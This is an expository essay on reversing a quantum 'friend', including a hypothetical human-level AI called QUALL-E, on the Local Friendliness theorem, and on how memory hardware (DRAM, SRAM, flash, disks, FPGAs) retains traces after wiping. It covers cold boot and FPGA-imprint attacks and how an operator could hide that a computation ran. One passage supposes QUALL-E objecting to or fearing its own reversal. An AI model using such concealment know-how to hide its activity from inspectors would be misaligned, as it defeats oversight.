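In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who looks at a quantum object while Wigner waits to hear the result. In the usual version, the friend measures a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 inside a sealed laboratory. The friend expects to see one value. But if Wigner applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, he gets a superposition of "the qubit is 0 and the friend saw 0" and "the qubit is 1 and the friend saw 1". Wigner found this absurd because it implied that his friend was "in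 a state of suspended animation" until the friend answered. He concluded that conscious beings must play a different role in quantum mechanics from measuring instruments.

*A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2022) describes an experiment based on the puzzle that David Deutsch proposed in 1985. The friend in the experiment is an artificial mind running on what would now be called a quantum computer. It measures the qubit and writes a note confirming that it saw one definite value, without revealing which. The experimenter then runs everything except the note backwards.

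| Stage | Qubit and observer | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0 + 1), ready | Blank |
| Observation | (0, saw 0) + (1, saw 1) | Blank |
| Writing | (0, saw 0) + (1, saw 1) | "I saw one value" |
| Reversal | (0 + 1), ready | "I saw one value" |

The note can survive because it is the same in both halves of the superposition. If it recorded the value, the last row would be (0, ready, note 0) + (1, ready, note 1). The qubit would then still be entangled with the note, so the original superposition would not return.

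The experimenter can check the reversal by testing whether the qubit is in its original superposition. After a perfect reversal, the qubit passes this test every time. If the note records the qubit's value, the qubit passes only half the time, as it would if the friend's observation had collapsed the superposition. If the notes for the two values differ only slightly, let v be their overlap, which is 1 if no measurement can tell them apart and 0 if some measurement always can. The qubit then passes at most (1 + v)/2 of the time.

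Deutsch argued that the observer would remember having known only one value, but the interference at the end would require both values. The observer would have to conclude that it had existed in multiple copies, which then merged. Deutsch took this as proof of Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs.

Wiseman and colleagues doubt that the note would be evidence of anything. A mind thinking about 0 might add a comma that it would have left out if it had been thinking about 1, and that comma would ruin the reversal. The observer therefore has to commit in advance to writing the same message whatever it sees. A second enormous quantum computer could check whether the observer had one of the two values in mind without finding out which. But anyone who trusted that check would already have to accept the quantum description of the experiment.

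The note is still a trace of the run, because it would not be there if the laboratory had been idle. To undo a quantum observation, the experimenter only has to ensure that nothing left behind depends on what the observer saw, which is easier than hiding that the observer ran at all.

### What a reversible mind would need

Wiseman and colleagues propose an experiment with a human-level AI, which they call QUALL-E, on a quantum computer. People first talk to QUALL-E for as long as they need to judge its intelligence, and the computer need not run reversibly during this stage. QUALL-E then receives a qubit and has about one second to observe it, think about the result and send a message to an experimenter called Alice. Alice makes a random choice between two actions:

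- She reads the message and records QUALL-E's result as her own.
- She sends the message back unread while the computer runs in reverse for another second, and then measures the restored qubit herself.

During those two seconds, nothing else that depends on QUALL-E's observation may leave the processor. The computer's classical electronics control the qubits and correct errors throughout, and nobody needs to reverse them. Their records and heat show that the machine ran, but they must not reveal what QUALL-E saw.

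A third participant, Bob, measures a second qubit that is entangled with QUALL-E's. He must be about a light-second away, a little closer than the Moon, so that no signal can pass between his measurement and QUALL-E's observation during the experiment.

Wiseman and colleagues also give a rough upper estimate of the computer's size:

1. They assume that human-level thought takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. At 10,000 elementary gates per operation, one second of thought takes 10¹⁹ gates.
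2. If about 10⁸ gates can work at the same time, the computation is 10¹¹ steps deep.
3. Moving data between distant qubits and building each gate from simpler ones multiplies the depth by 1,000, to 10¹⁴.
4. To save time, the machine keeps a full history, with one extra bit for every gate. With working space, it needs 3 × 10¹⁹ logical qubits. Each logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of roughly 1,000 physical qubits.

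At 189 microseconds per step, one second of thought would take nearly 600 years. For a 99% chance of completing the forward and backward runs without an error, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻³⁵ per logical qubit per step.

QUALL-E would have to run about 10¹⁰ times faster to think at human speed. Wiseman and colleagues think better hardware and error correction could plausibly make it 10⁴ to 10⁶ times faster, and exploiting the structure of the AI program could add another factor of 10³ to 10⁴. Together, these gains would be enough only at the top of both ranges. The depth would fall by a further factor of 1,000 for a mind that needed only 10¹² operations per second, which is about what they estimate GPT-3 needs to write at human speed.

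### The Local Friendliness theorem

The experiment would test a theorem about whether QUALL-E's observation was a definite event even when Alice undoes it. Bong and colleagues proved the original version in 2020. It shows that quantum predictions conflict with two assumptions: that observed events are absolute, and that freely made choices are uncorrelated with anything outside their possible future influence. Critics could escape by denying that the "friend" in a given experiment was an observer. Wiseman and colleagues therefore replaced the first assumption with three about thoughts, which gives four in all:

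- **Local Agency.** An experimenter's random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events that a light signal from the choice could not reach.
- **Physical Supervenience.** Every thought depends on physical events at some place and time in a brain or processor.
- **Ego Absolutism.** My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not just real for me or in one branch of the world.
- **Friendliness.** If a system displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as my own.

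According to the theorem, these four cannot all be true if human-level AI can run on a digital computer and large, fast quantum computers are possible.

To see why, label every result +1 or −1. Let A₁ be Alice's result when she reads the message and A₂ her result when she reverses QUALL-E. Let B₁ and B₂ be Bob's results for his two possible measurements. Angle brackets mean an average over many runs. The proof sets a limit on the total

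−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩.

1. The four assumptions imply that QUALL-E's result c has one definite value in every run, and that c does not depend on what Alice and Bob choose. Consider the runs with c = +1.
2. When Alice reads the message, A₁ = c = +1. The first two terms become −⟨B₁⟩ + ⟨B₂⟩.
3. Bob's averages do not depend on Alice's choice, so they are the same when she reverses QUALL-E. The total is therefore −⟨B₁(1 + A₂)⟩ + ⟨B₂(1 − A₂)⟩.
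4. Since B₁ and B₂ are always +1 or −1, the two terms are at most 1 + ⟨A₂⟩ and 1 − ⟨A₂⟩. Alice's average does not depend on Bob's choice, so the total is at most 2. The same steps give the same limit for c = −1.

Quantum theory predicts that each term can contribute 0.707, for a total of 2.83. Experimenters usually subtract the limit of 2, so a score above 0 is a violation and the largest possible score is 0.828.

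The theorem doesn't say which assumption is false, and different accounts of quantum theory reject different ones.

| Account | What it rejects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables, such as Bohmian mechanics | Local Agency | A choice can affect distant events at once |
| Single-mind version of many worlds | Physical Supervenience | Minds follow something beyond the physical state |
| Everett's many worlds and other "relativist" views | Ego Absolutism | Thoughts are real only relative to a branch, person or system |
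| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness | Error correction removes the collapses that would make QUALL-E's thoughts definite |
| Roger Penrose's theory | Human-level AI | Human intelligence depends on a process no algorithm can follow |
| Collapse caused by thinking | Large, fast quantum computers | A superposition of two different thoughts cannot form |

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects to the first step of the proof. He suggests that the observation might split the friend into two, one who sees 0 and one who sees 1, and that only one friend remains after Alice acts. Both friends' thoughts could be absolutely real, so none of the four assumptions would fail. But there would no longer be a single c for Alice's result to match, so the limit would not follow.

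This differs from the usual many-worlds picture because the friend splits but Alice does not. Kent thinks such a split could happen in some single-world theories. In certain collapse theories, for example, the laboratory might briefly contain two versions of the friend, each with half the normal density of matter, and both might be conscious.

Kent proposes closing the gap by also assuming that a conscious observer has at most one successor at any later time. The assumption makes the theorem harder to escape on logical grounds, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks people could split. Kent himself finds it plausible that the experiment would confirm quantum theory, that the friend's observations would be absolute events, and that the added assumption would be false.

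### Agents that researchers have reversed

Bong and colleagues tested their inequality with the path of a single photon as the friend. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, used chains of up to 17 qubits as the friend. The qubits all stay at 0 if the friend observes 0 and all flip to 1 if it observes 1.

Zeng and colleagues rate each friend by its "branch factor", roughly how much harder it is to make its two states interfere than to tell them apart. For a chain of n qubits, interference requires flipping all n, while telling the states apart takes one operation on one qubit, so the branch factor is n − 1. They found violations up to a branch factor of 4 (five qubits) on IBM's ibm_torino processor and 16 (17 qubits) on Quantinuum's H1-1.

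Because of noise, some runs may never have contained the intended friend. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the friend's state must match the intended one with a fidelity above 93.66%, but the threshold in their formula, 1 − s/6, depends on the score s. It is 93.66% for a score of 0.38, 86.2% for the maximum score of 0.828, and 98.3% for a weak violation of 0.1. They estimated the fidelity from the error rates of individual gates and did not measure the friend's state directly.

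A row of matching qubits does nothing with what it observes. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, built four friends that act, using circuits of six to eight qubits on IBM's ibm_marrakesh processor:

- The reflex agent records the qubit's value and switches a second qubit on if the value is 1.
- The guessing agent records the value and predicts the result of a second measurement. A fixed rotation between the measurements gives the prediction a 75% chance of being right.
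- The betting agent bets that the second result will be 1. It stakes ¼ if it first saw 0 and ¾ if it first saw 1, and updates a two-qubit "wallet" with the outcome.
- The always-¾ agent plays the same game but ignores what it saw.

The experimenters worked out each agent's policy in advance and built it into the circuit, so the agents did not calculate probabilities themselves. When Alice chose to reverse an agent, the processor undid all of the agent's actions, including the bet and the payout. Each agent went through ten sets of 10,000 runs.

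| Agent | Two-qubit gates if Alice reads | Two-qubit gates if she reverses | Score | Estimated reading error | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 3 | 5 | 0.465 ± 0.009 | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Guessing | 4 | 7 | 0.435 ± 0.013 | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Always ¾ | 4 | 7 | 0.378 ± 0.019 | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| Betting | 5 | 9 | 0.306 ± 0.012 | 1.7% | 6.7% |

The last two columns cover cases where Alice misreads the agent's record. If she does so in a fraction ε of runs, the limit on the score rises from 0 to 4ε. All four agents still scored above the raised limit, although Laux and Cavalcanti estimated the errors in separate calibration runs.

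When Alice left the agents alone, they mostly behaved as designed. The guessing agent was right 71.5% of the time, and the betting agent chose the intended stake in 92% of the runs in which it saw 0 and 99% of those in which it saw 1.

The scores fall as the agents become more complex. Ordinary hardware noise can explain this, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from any effect of complexity itself. The experiment also leaves two large loopholes. Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, but the longest circuit would have required them to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. The same chip also generated their random choices.

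A violation also does not prove that the reversal left no record. Suppose everything works perfectly, except that a record of what the friend saw leaks out, with an overlap v between its two versions. The score is then √2(1 + v) − 2, which is positive whenever v is above 0.41. Just above that threshold, an inspector with the leaked record could name the value correctly about 95% of the time. Even the reflex agent's score of 0.465 is compatible with a leak that would let the inspector name the value correctly 83% of the time.

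### Did the undone events happen?

When an ordinary reversible computer simulates an observer and then uncomputes the simulation, every intermediate state is a definite pattern of zeros and ones. Most people would say that the simulated events happened, even if no record of them remains. Evans makes the same point in *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?* about a person in an isolated classical system that eventually returns to its starting state. The Local Friendliness theorem makes this answer harder to defend for a quantum observer. If the predicted violations of its inequalities occur with an observer like QUALL-E, anyone who holds that the observer's undone thoughts were single, absolute events must give up another of the theorem's assumptions or accept a loophole such as Kent's.

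Evans compares the reversed friend to a patient who is conscious during an operation but takes a drug that prevents her from remembering it. The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell argues that such a patient should fear the pain beforehand as much as if she were going to remember it. The person on the operating table will be psychologically continuous with the person now waiting, and forgetting the operation afterward doesn't change that.

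Evans applies this reasoning to a friend who will be tortured in the laboratory if her measurement has a certain outcome, before Wigner reverses everything. Evans concludes that she should be afraid, because her connection to the person in the laboratory is the same whether or not the reversal follows.

The comparison fails because the operation leaves records. The surgeon remembers it and the hospital has notes, so there is a fact about what the patient felt. A perfect reversal leaves no record inside or outside the laboratory, and the friend comes out not having aged. Evans thinks it is unclear whether there is any fact about what happened to her. His argument for fear therefore shows what the friend should care about if she will have experiences in the laboratory, but not that she will have them.

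He raises two further doubts. Measurement may be inherently irreversible, in which case the friend either measures nothing or cannot be reversed. Someone who can leave no mark on the outside world also may not count as an agent.

*Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that suggests an answer to the second doubt. Wigner sends the friend a message in a superposition of two instructions, such as "flip this bit" and "do nothing". She reads it and acts on a separate register, and Wigner then reverses her memory but leaves the register alone. After he adjusts the message and repeats the process, the register has undergone a quantum operation that neither instruction could have produced alone. The friend's work has a lasting effect, though she has no memory of it and nothing records which instruction she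 followed. Cladera-Rosselló and colleagues demonstrated the scheme using single photons for every role, including the friend's, and achieved an average fidelity of 98.85% over 16 settings.

Wiseman and colleagues treat these questions as practical ones for QUALL-E, an AI with human-level abilities. QUALL-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a replacement. The researchers would require its consent and an ethics committee's approval, and they suggest that it may need the right to withdraw during any run. However, if QUALL-E's decision to withdraw depended on what it had seen, the decision would carry information about the result out of the processor.

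### Does lowering entropy erase memories?

Reversing an observer lowers the entropy that the observation created. Lorenzo Maccone argued in *Quantum Solution to the Arrow-of-Time Dilemma* (2009) that any process that lowers entropy must also erase the memory of itself. Such processes might then be common without anyone knowing. The second law of thermodynamics would hold for everything people can remember because they cannot remember the exceptions.

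His argument depends on how entropy and correlation are related. For a system and an observer's memory,

entropy of the system + entropy of the memory = entropy of the pair + correlation between them.

If the pair is isolated, its joint entropy stays constant. The two separate entropies can then fall only if the correlation falls by the same amount, and a memory of the system is a correlation with it. (A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents without making anyone forget, because it releases more entropy into the kitchen.)

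In a 2010 comment on the paper, David Jennings and Terry Rudolph argued that the argument was incomplete and gave a counterexample. The correlation in the equation includes both quantum correlations and the classical ones an ordinary memory uses, so the total can fall while the classical part grows.

Two qubits, one the system and the other the memory, are enough to show this. They start in an equal mixture of three entangled states, 00 + 11, 00 − 11 and 01 + 10. A reversible operation can turn these states into 00, 11 and 01.

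| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two entropies | 2 bits | 1.84 bits |
| Total correlation | 0.42 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Correlation between direct readings of the two qubits | 0.08 bits | 0.25 bits |

The entropies and the total correlation both fall by 0.16 bits, yet measuring the memory qubit now gives three times as much information about the system. Maccone's conclusion holds for a perfect reversal of Wigner's friend, which removes every correlation that the observation created. But an operator cannot infer from a fall in entropy alone that an observer has forgotten.

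## What does hardware keep after a wipe?

People clear a computer by deleting files, overwriting them or switching off the power, and rarely by running it backwards. They usually consider the data erased once the old bits can no longer be read back. But a memory cell stores its bit as an electric charge, a voltage or the magnetization of a patch of metal, and the computer reads 0 or 1 depending on which side of a threshold that quantity falls. Cells that read the same can therefore still carry a trace of what they held before. Devices vary greatly in how long this trace lasts and how hard it is to measure.

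### Working memory

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each cell stores a 0 or 1 as the charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can keep their data for much longer, as *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) explains. Without refreshing, a cell eventually settles into its "ground state", which is 0 in some parts of a chip and 1 in others, depending on the wiring.

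In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long memory takes to lose its contents once it is no longer refreshed. They filled the memory of machines made between 1999 and 2007 with a random-looking pattern, stopped refreshing it and counted the errors. Completely decayed memory still matches such a pattern in half its bits by chance, so an error rate of 50% means nothing is left. At normal operating temperatures, the machine whose memory decayed fastest reached this point in about 2.5 seconds. The paper gives an average of 35 seconds for the slowest, although its table shows a 1999 machine with only 41% errors after a minute.

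Cooling slows the leak. The team turned cans of compressed-air duster upside down and sprayed the chips, which brought them to about −50 °C.

| Machine | Time without power | Errors when warm | Errors at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 minute | 41% | None |
| 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

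They also kept one module in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, for an hour, and only 0.17% of its bits were wrong afterwards. An attacker can therefore spray the memory of a running computer, cut the power, move the modules to another machine and copy their contents. Security researchers call this a cold boot attack.

The attacker can repair many of the errors because the decay is predictable. Only about 0.05% of cells decayed to the opposite of the expected ground state. A cell that still differs from its ground state therefore almost certainly holds its original value, while a cell in its ground state may have decayed. Software also tends to store encryption keys with a lot of redundancy. Programs that use AES, a standard cipher, keep a table of values computed from the key, and Halderman and colleagues used this table to reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds when 10% of the bits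 had decayed. For RSA, another common system, a program may store the private key as five related numbers. *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (Ajani and Bright, 2024) describes a method by Heninger and Shacham that usually recovers the whole key from a random 27% of the bits in those numbers.

Newer memory decays faster at room temperature. The firmware company 3mdeb tested twelve modules of the two most recent generations, DDR4 and DDR5, at about 18 °C. In its *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), eleven modules passed the cut-off of 49.5% errors within seven seconds, and the three desktop DDR5 modules had lost everything before the testers could restore power. The other module, a 4-gigabyte Kingston, had 0.13% errors when power was restored immediately, 6% after 20 seconds and 48% after 80 seconds, and took two minutes to pass the cut-off. An 8-gigabyte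 module from the same product line lost nearly everything immediately. *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), also by 3mdeb, therefore recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a computer unattended.

The company ran each series only once and did not cool the modules, so its results are of little use for judging a cold boot attack on current memory. The cut-off is also better suited to reading unknown data than to the run-or-idle test. If an inspector knows exactly what pattern a program would have left, they can combine many bits that are each weak evidence at an error rate of 49.5%. About 250,000 such bits, or 31 kilobytes, would be enough to tell with 99.4% accuracy whether the pattern had been there, provided the errors are independent.

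An attacker can also avoid the decay by keeping the memory powered. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*, connected DDR4 laptop modules to an external supply before moving them from one computer to another. With the best wiring, between 12% and 76% of the data survived the move at room temperature, depending on the module. The team raised the figure to 94% for one brand by storing data only in positions where earlier tests had shown it would survive. An attacker could not choose where the victim's data is stored, so the 12% to 76% range is a better guide to the threat.

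Restarting a computer does not clear its memory either. Latzo, Hantke and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware*, restarted a virtual machine with 2 gigabytes of memory and copied the memory over a network. The restart and the copying together changed only about 30 megabytes. Servers with error-correcting memory usually overwrite all of it when they start, but an attacker can move the modules to a computer that does not. The paper also notes that newer modules are less vulnerable to such transplants than older ones, and that the scrambling many of them apply to data has not proved an effective defence.

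Full memory encryption and deliberate erasure at power-off or power-on offer better protection. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) explores ways to make ordinary chips destroy their contents quickly, including copying one row of cells over many others at once. Small devices often lack such defences. *DeepFreeze* (2021) examines a cold boot attack that recovers a machine-learning model from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

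An operator who controls the machine has an easier task than someone protecting the data on a stolen laptop. The operator can overwrite the memory, cut the power and leave the modules at room temperature for far longer than the two minutes 3mdeb recommends. Very little of the charge should then depend on the old data.

### On-chip memory and interrupted wipes

Processors also keep data in small memories on the chip. A cell of static memory, or SRAM, consists of two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair holds its value without refreshing for as long as it has power. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) reports that SRAM keeps very little after even a brief loss of power, and that many secure systems therefore now store their keys there to defeat cold boot attacks.

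This protection fails if the memory never loses power. Modern chips power different parts separately, as *SRAM Has No Chill* points out. In the Volt Boot attack, an attacker holds a steady voltage on the right power pin while switching the rest of the system off and on. The processor restarts, but its caches and internal memory keep their old values, which Nino and colleagues report attackers can recover in full.

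Some secure chips have sensors that detect tampering and trigger an immediate wipe. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) found a way to stop a chip before it can wipe itself. They used FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading a new design.

1. A transistor needs more voltage to switch other transistors than a memory cell needs to keep its value. There is therefore a narrow range in which the chip cannot compute but still holds its data.
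2. The attacker drops the supply voltage into this range very quickly. The clock signal, which makes the circuits act in step, stops spreading through the chip.
3. A sensor may detect the change, but the circuit that should wipe the data waits for a clock tick that never arrives.
4. The attacker reads the frozen registers, the small cells that hold the values in current use.

Mitard and colleagues demonstrated two ways to carry out the last step. One is to shine an infrared laser on the back of the chip while slightly varying the supply voltage at a known frequency. The reflected light varies at that frequency where a transistor is switched on, which reveals the value of each cell. The other is to send high-frequency signals into the chip's power lines and measure the response, which changes slightly with the contents of the registers. Either method can work from a single reading, so mixing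 the data with fresh random numbers at every step does not protect it.

Researchers responded with circuits that clear the registers as soon as the clock stops, without waiting for another tick. In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) defeated one of these by cooling the chip. They used an AMD FPGA running a version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design. A temperature alarm would wipe an AES key if the chip fell below −40 °C. At room temperature, a sudden voltage drop triggered the clock sensor, which wiped the key. At −36 °C, the sensor reacted too slowly to wipe the key before the voltage drop halted the chip. When the team restored the voltage, the key was still in the registers.

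Extreme cold can stop a chip's clock without any change to the power supply. Dana and colleagues poured liquid nitrogen on three types of chip, and the clocks failed at about −100, −150 and −176 °C. One chip stopped responding for nearly six minutes, and its counters then resumed from the values they had stopped at.

The combined attack requires a good deal of access. The team removed about 99% of the capacitance from the circuit board's core supply so that the voltage could fall fast enough, and connected an external supply. They also built a countermeasure from 1,500 small oscillators that heat the area around the sensor. In the same chamber, these raised the chip's temperature from −29 °C to −22.5 °C, enough for the sensor to work again.

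Neither attack recovers data from a register that has already been wiped. Dana and colleagues distinguish their method from data remanence for this reason. Their method threatens an operator who relies on a captured machine to wipe itself, but not one who finishes wiping the machine before anyone else can reach it.

### Flash drives

A flash cell stores a bit as electrons trapped in an insulated layer, where they can remain for years without power. A solid-state drive can write a small group of cells, called a page, but can erase only a much larger block. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive therefore writes the new version elsewhere and marks the old pages as out of date, but those pages may keep their contents until the drive needs the space. Drives also have spare blocks, which ordinary software cannot address, to spread wear and replace worn cells.

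Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, took drives apart and read the chips directly. They put 1,000 small files on one drive and found as many as 16 out-of-date copies of some of them. Programs meant to erase a single file by overwriting it left between 4% and 75% of its contents on the solid-state drives. Overwriting all the space the computer could address worked better, and doing it twice usually, but not always, removed everything.

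Scrubbing is meant to destroy an old page without erasing the whole block. The drive charges every cell in the page so that they all read 0. Hasan and Ray (2020) showed in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage* that this can leave the old data readable. A cell that already held 0 has been losing charge since the drive first wrote it, while a cell that held 1 receives its charge during the scrub, so their charges differ slightly. Hasan and Ray started an erase and cut it short, which made some cells flip before others and revealed part or all of the old page. They did this through the chip's normal digital interface, without a laser or microscope. Their remedy is to adjust the charge added during the scrub to the age of the data.

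Overwriting a drive can leave behind out-of-date copies and data in its spare space. Erasing every block deals with both, and so does destroying the key if the drive has encrypted everything it stored.

### Magnetic disks

A hard disk stores bits as the direction of magnetization in tiny regions of a metal film. In 1996 Peter Gutmann warned in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* that overwriting does not fully remove the old pattern. For example, a 1 written over a 1 might give a signal of 1.05, and a 1 written over a 0 a signal of 0.95. The write head also does not follow exactly the same path each time, so the edges of an old track can survive beside the new one. Gutmann proposed up to 35 overwrites, with patterns chosen to cover the various ways drives then encoded data. Many people applied all 35 to every disk, although he later explained that no single drive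 needed them all.

Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar tested the warning in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008) by examining overwritten disks with a magnetic force microscope, which maps magnetization at very small scales. They could identify an old bit correctly 92% of the time in the best case, a disk that had held nothing before the overwritten data. On a disk that had been in ordinary use, the figure was 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The chance of recovering data without an error falls very quickly as the length of the data increases.

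| Data to recover | Best case, 92% per bit | Used disk, 56% per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 92% | 56% |
| 1 byte | 51% | 1% |
| 32-byte key | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 1-kilobyte file | 2 × 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰¹⁵ |

This is strong evidence that a single overwrite is enough to keep a file secret. But an inspector who already has a copy of the file can easily detect a trace of it, even on a disk from which nobody could recover a short unknown password. The inspector compares the copy with the bits guessed from the microscope readings. If 56% of the guesses are right and their errors are independent, about 1,700 bits, or 220 bytes, are enough to tell with 99.4% accuracy whether the disk once held the file.

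### How a held value slows a transistor

Even after every cell is wiped, the transistors may retain changes that occurred while they held the old data. Digital chips use two kinds of transistors, called PMOS and NMOS. Holding a 0 on a circuit's input steadily stresses its PMOS transistors, and holding a 1 stresses its NMOS transistors. Under this stress, charge moves into the thin insulating layer that controls the transistor. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, so it reacts slightly more slowly. Engineers call this effect bias temperature instability, and heat makes it worse.

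When the stress ends, the transistor partly recovers. PMOS and NMOS transistors slow down by different amounts and recover at different rates, so the chip's timing depends on which value it held. This transistor imprint affects memory cells as well as wiring. Halderman and colleagues cite Gutmann's advice that a key should not stay in one memory location for more than several minutes.

Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pentimento* that someone can read the imprint remotely on a rented FPGA. Amazon and other cloud companies rent these chips to one customer at a time and wipe them between customers. The wipe removes the previous customer's design and data, but it cannot restore the transistors to their earlier state.

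Drewes and colleagues measured the routes that carry signals across the chip. A signal on a route passes through a chain of transistors, and each one adds a little to the delay. If the route carries the same bit for many hours, all those small changes build up in the same direction. The sensor is itself an FPGA design that any customer could load:

1. It recreates the route, with a pulse generator at one end and a line of 64 short delay elements at the other.
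2. It sends a change from 0 to 1 along the route. After a fixed time, a row of registers records how far the change has travelled along the line.
3. It does the same with a change from 1 to 0.
4. It subtracts one distance from the other, which isolates the effect of the imprint on the route, and converts the result to time at 2.8 picoseconds per element. (A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.)
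5. It averages many readings taken with slightly different timings, which makes it possible to detect shifts much smaller than 2.8 picoseconds.

### Results on new and rented chips

The team put a new FPGA in an oven at 60 °C and held random bits on 64 routes for 200 hours, measuring once an hour. The delay difference rose on routes that held a 1 and fell on those that held a 0. They then repeated the test on an Amazon chip that could have been in service for four years.

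| Normal delay of the route | Shift after 200 hours, new chip | Shift after 200 hours, Amazon chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 picoseconds | 1 to 2 picoseconds | Up to 0.2 picoseconds |
| 2,000 picoseconds | 2 to 3 picoseconds | Up to 0.4 picoseconds |
| 5,000 picoseconds | 5 to 6 picoseconds | Up to 1 picosecond |
| 10,000 picoseconds | 10 to 11 picoseconds | Up to 2 picoseconds |

The rented chip gave smaller shifts because older transistors change less, and noisier readings because the team could not control the temperature in Amazon's data centre. The two groups of routes still drifted apart, upwards for 1 and downwards for 0.

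This experiment simulates an attack on the seller of a design. Amazon lets customers run other people's FPGA designs without seeing their contents, which may include a secret key or the weights of a neural network. An attacker can measure the routes on a fresh chip, run the design, and measure again every hour to see which way each route has shifted.

Recovering the previous customer's data is harder because the attacker has no measurements from before the run. Drewes and colleagues held random bits on 64 routes of an Amazon chip for 200 hours without measuring anything. Then, acting as the next customer, they set every route to 0 and measured hourly for 25 hours. Routes that had held a 1 began to recover immediately, and their delay difference fell relative to routes that had held a 0 throughout. This recovery revealed the earlier value, though the separation was again less clear than in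 the oven.

### What the attacker must know beforehand

The attacker needs to know where on the chip the secret was. This is realistic for some designs that are published ready-made, where users add only their own keys or data. The same requirement limits what an inspector can learn about an unfamiliar program, because the sensor measures chosen routes and nobody can choose them without a plan of the circuit.

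The next customer must also get the same physical chip. Drewes and colleagues often received errors suggesting that an Amazon region had no more FPGAs available. They suggest that an attacker could rent all the free chips just before the victim finishes, to be sure of getting the victim's chip when it returns to the pool.

Finally, the secret must have stayed in place for many hours, on a route long enough to measure. Drewes and colleagues worked out the route lengths for 20 sensitive items in OpenTitan. Most of the routes have delays of only a few hundred picoseconds, while the shortest route in the experiments had a delay of 1,000. The routes for one 256-bit AES key average 360 picoseconds. If the shift on a rented chip is proportional to route length, as the results suggest, it would be at most about 0.07 picoseconds on a route of that length. Every route for a 128-bit key in the flash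 memory controller is longer than 1,200 picoseconds. The attack as demonstrated might expose the 128-bit key, but would probably miss most of the 256-bit key without a better sensor or a longer run.

More precise equipment can detect smaller imprints. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment by Zick and colleagues, who held data in an FPGA's memory cells for 922 hours at high temperature and then left the chip unpowered for several weeks. They could still recover the data by using an external oscillator to measure time to within femtoseconds, or thousandths of a picosecond. Attaching such a device requires physical access to the chip, which an inspector may have but a cloud customer does not.

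An attacker with physical access can also speed up the imprint while a secret is still in use. SRAM cells tend to take a particular value at power-on, and ageing changes that tendency. Nino and colleagues' UntrustZone attack accelerates the ageing and then reads the imprint from the power-on values. It recovered AES keys from 13 devices in less than 24 hours each, even though the chips' security features prevented other software from reading the keys directly.

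### How the imprint fades

After the first 200 hours in the oven, Drewes and colleagues reversed every bit and continued for another 200. Routes that had held a 1 returned to their original timing in about 30 to 50 hours, but routes that had held a 0 had not fully recovered by the end. By comparison, heat left by the previous user disappears from a cloud FPGA within a few minutes.

Because the imprints fade at different rates, an operator who holds the opposite values for two days may cancel the imprint of the old 1s but leave much of the imprint of the old 0s. Setting every route to 0 helps the routes that held 1s recover but keeps those that held 0s under the same stress.

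Preventing the imprint is easier than removing it. Drewes and colleagues suggest inverting sensitive data regularly, such as every hour, so that neither kind of transistor is under stress for long. A designer can also keep sensitive routes short, change keys often or move the data around the chip, although moving it spreads a weaker imprint over more places. After the run, a customer can pay to keep the chip while it recovers, or the cloud company can withhold it from new customers for days or weeks. Drewes and colleagues told Amazon about the problem in July 2022. They doubt that manufacturers can eliminate it, since it is a basic property of modern transistors and more pronounced in newer ones.

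Inverting the data every hour hides their values better than it hides the fact that a computation ran. A route that spent half its time at 1 will age differently from one that sat at 0 on an idle chip, and heat from the computation speeds up the ageing. To hide that fact too, the operator would have to put the idle chip through the same cycle of inversions at the same temperature.

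## Can a program run without its host computer showing it?

To wipe data from memory, an operator has to know which cells held it. This is hard on an ordinary computer because a program hands its text, pictures and sound to the operating system, which makes its own copies. Some of these stay in memory long after the program has closed.

### Copies that outlive a program

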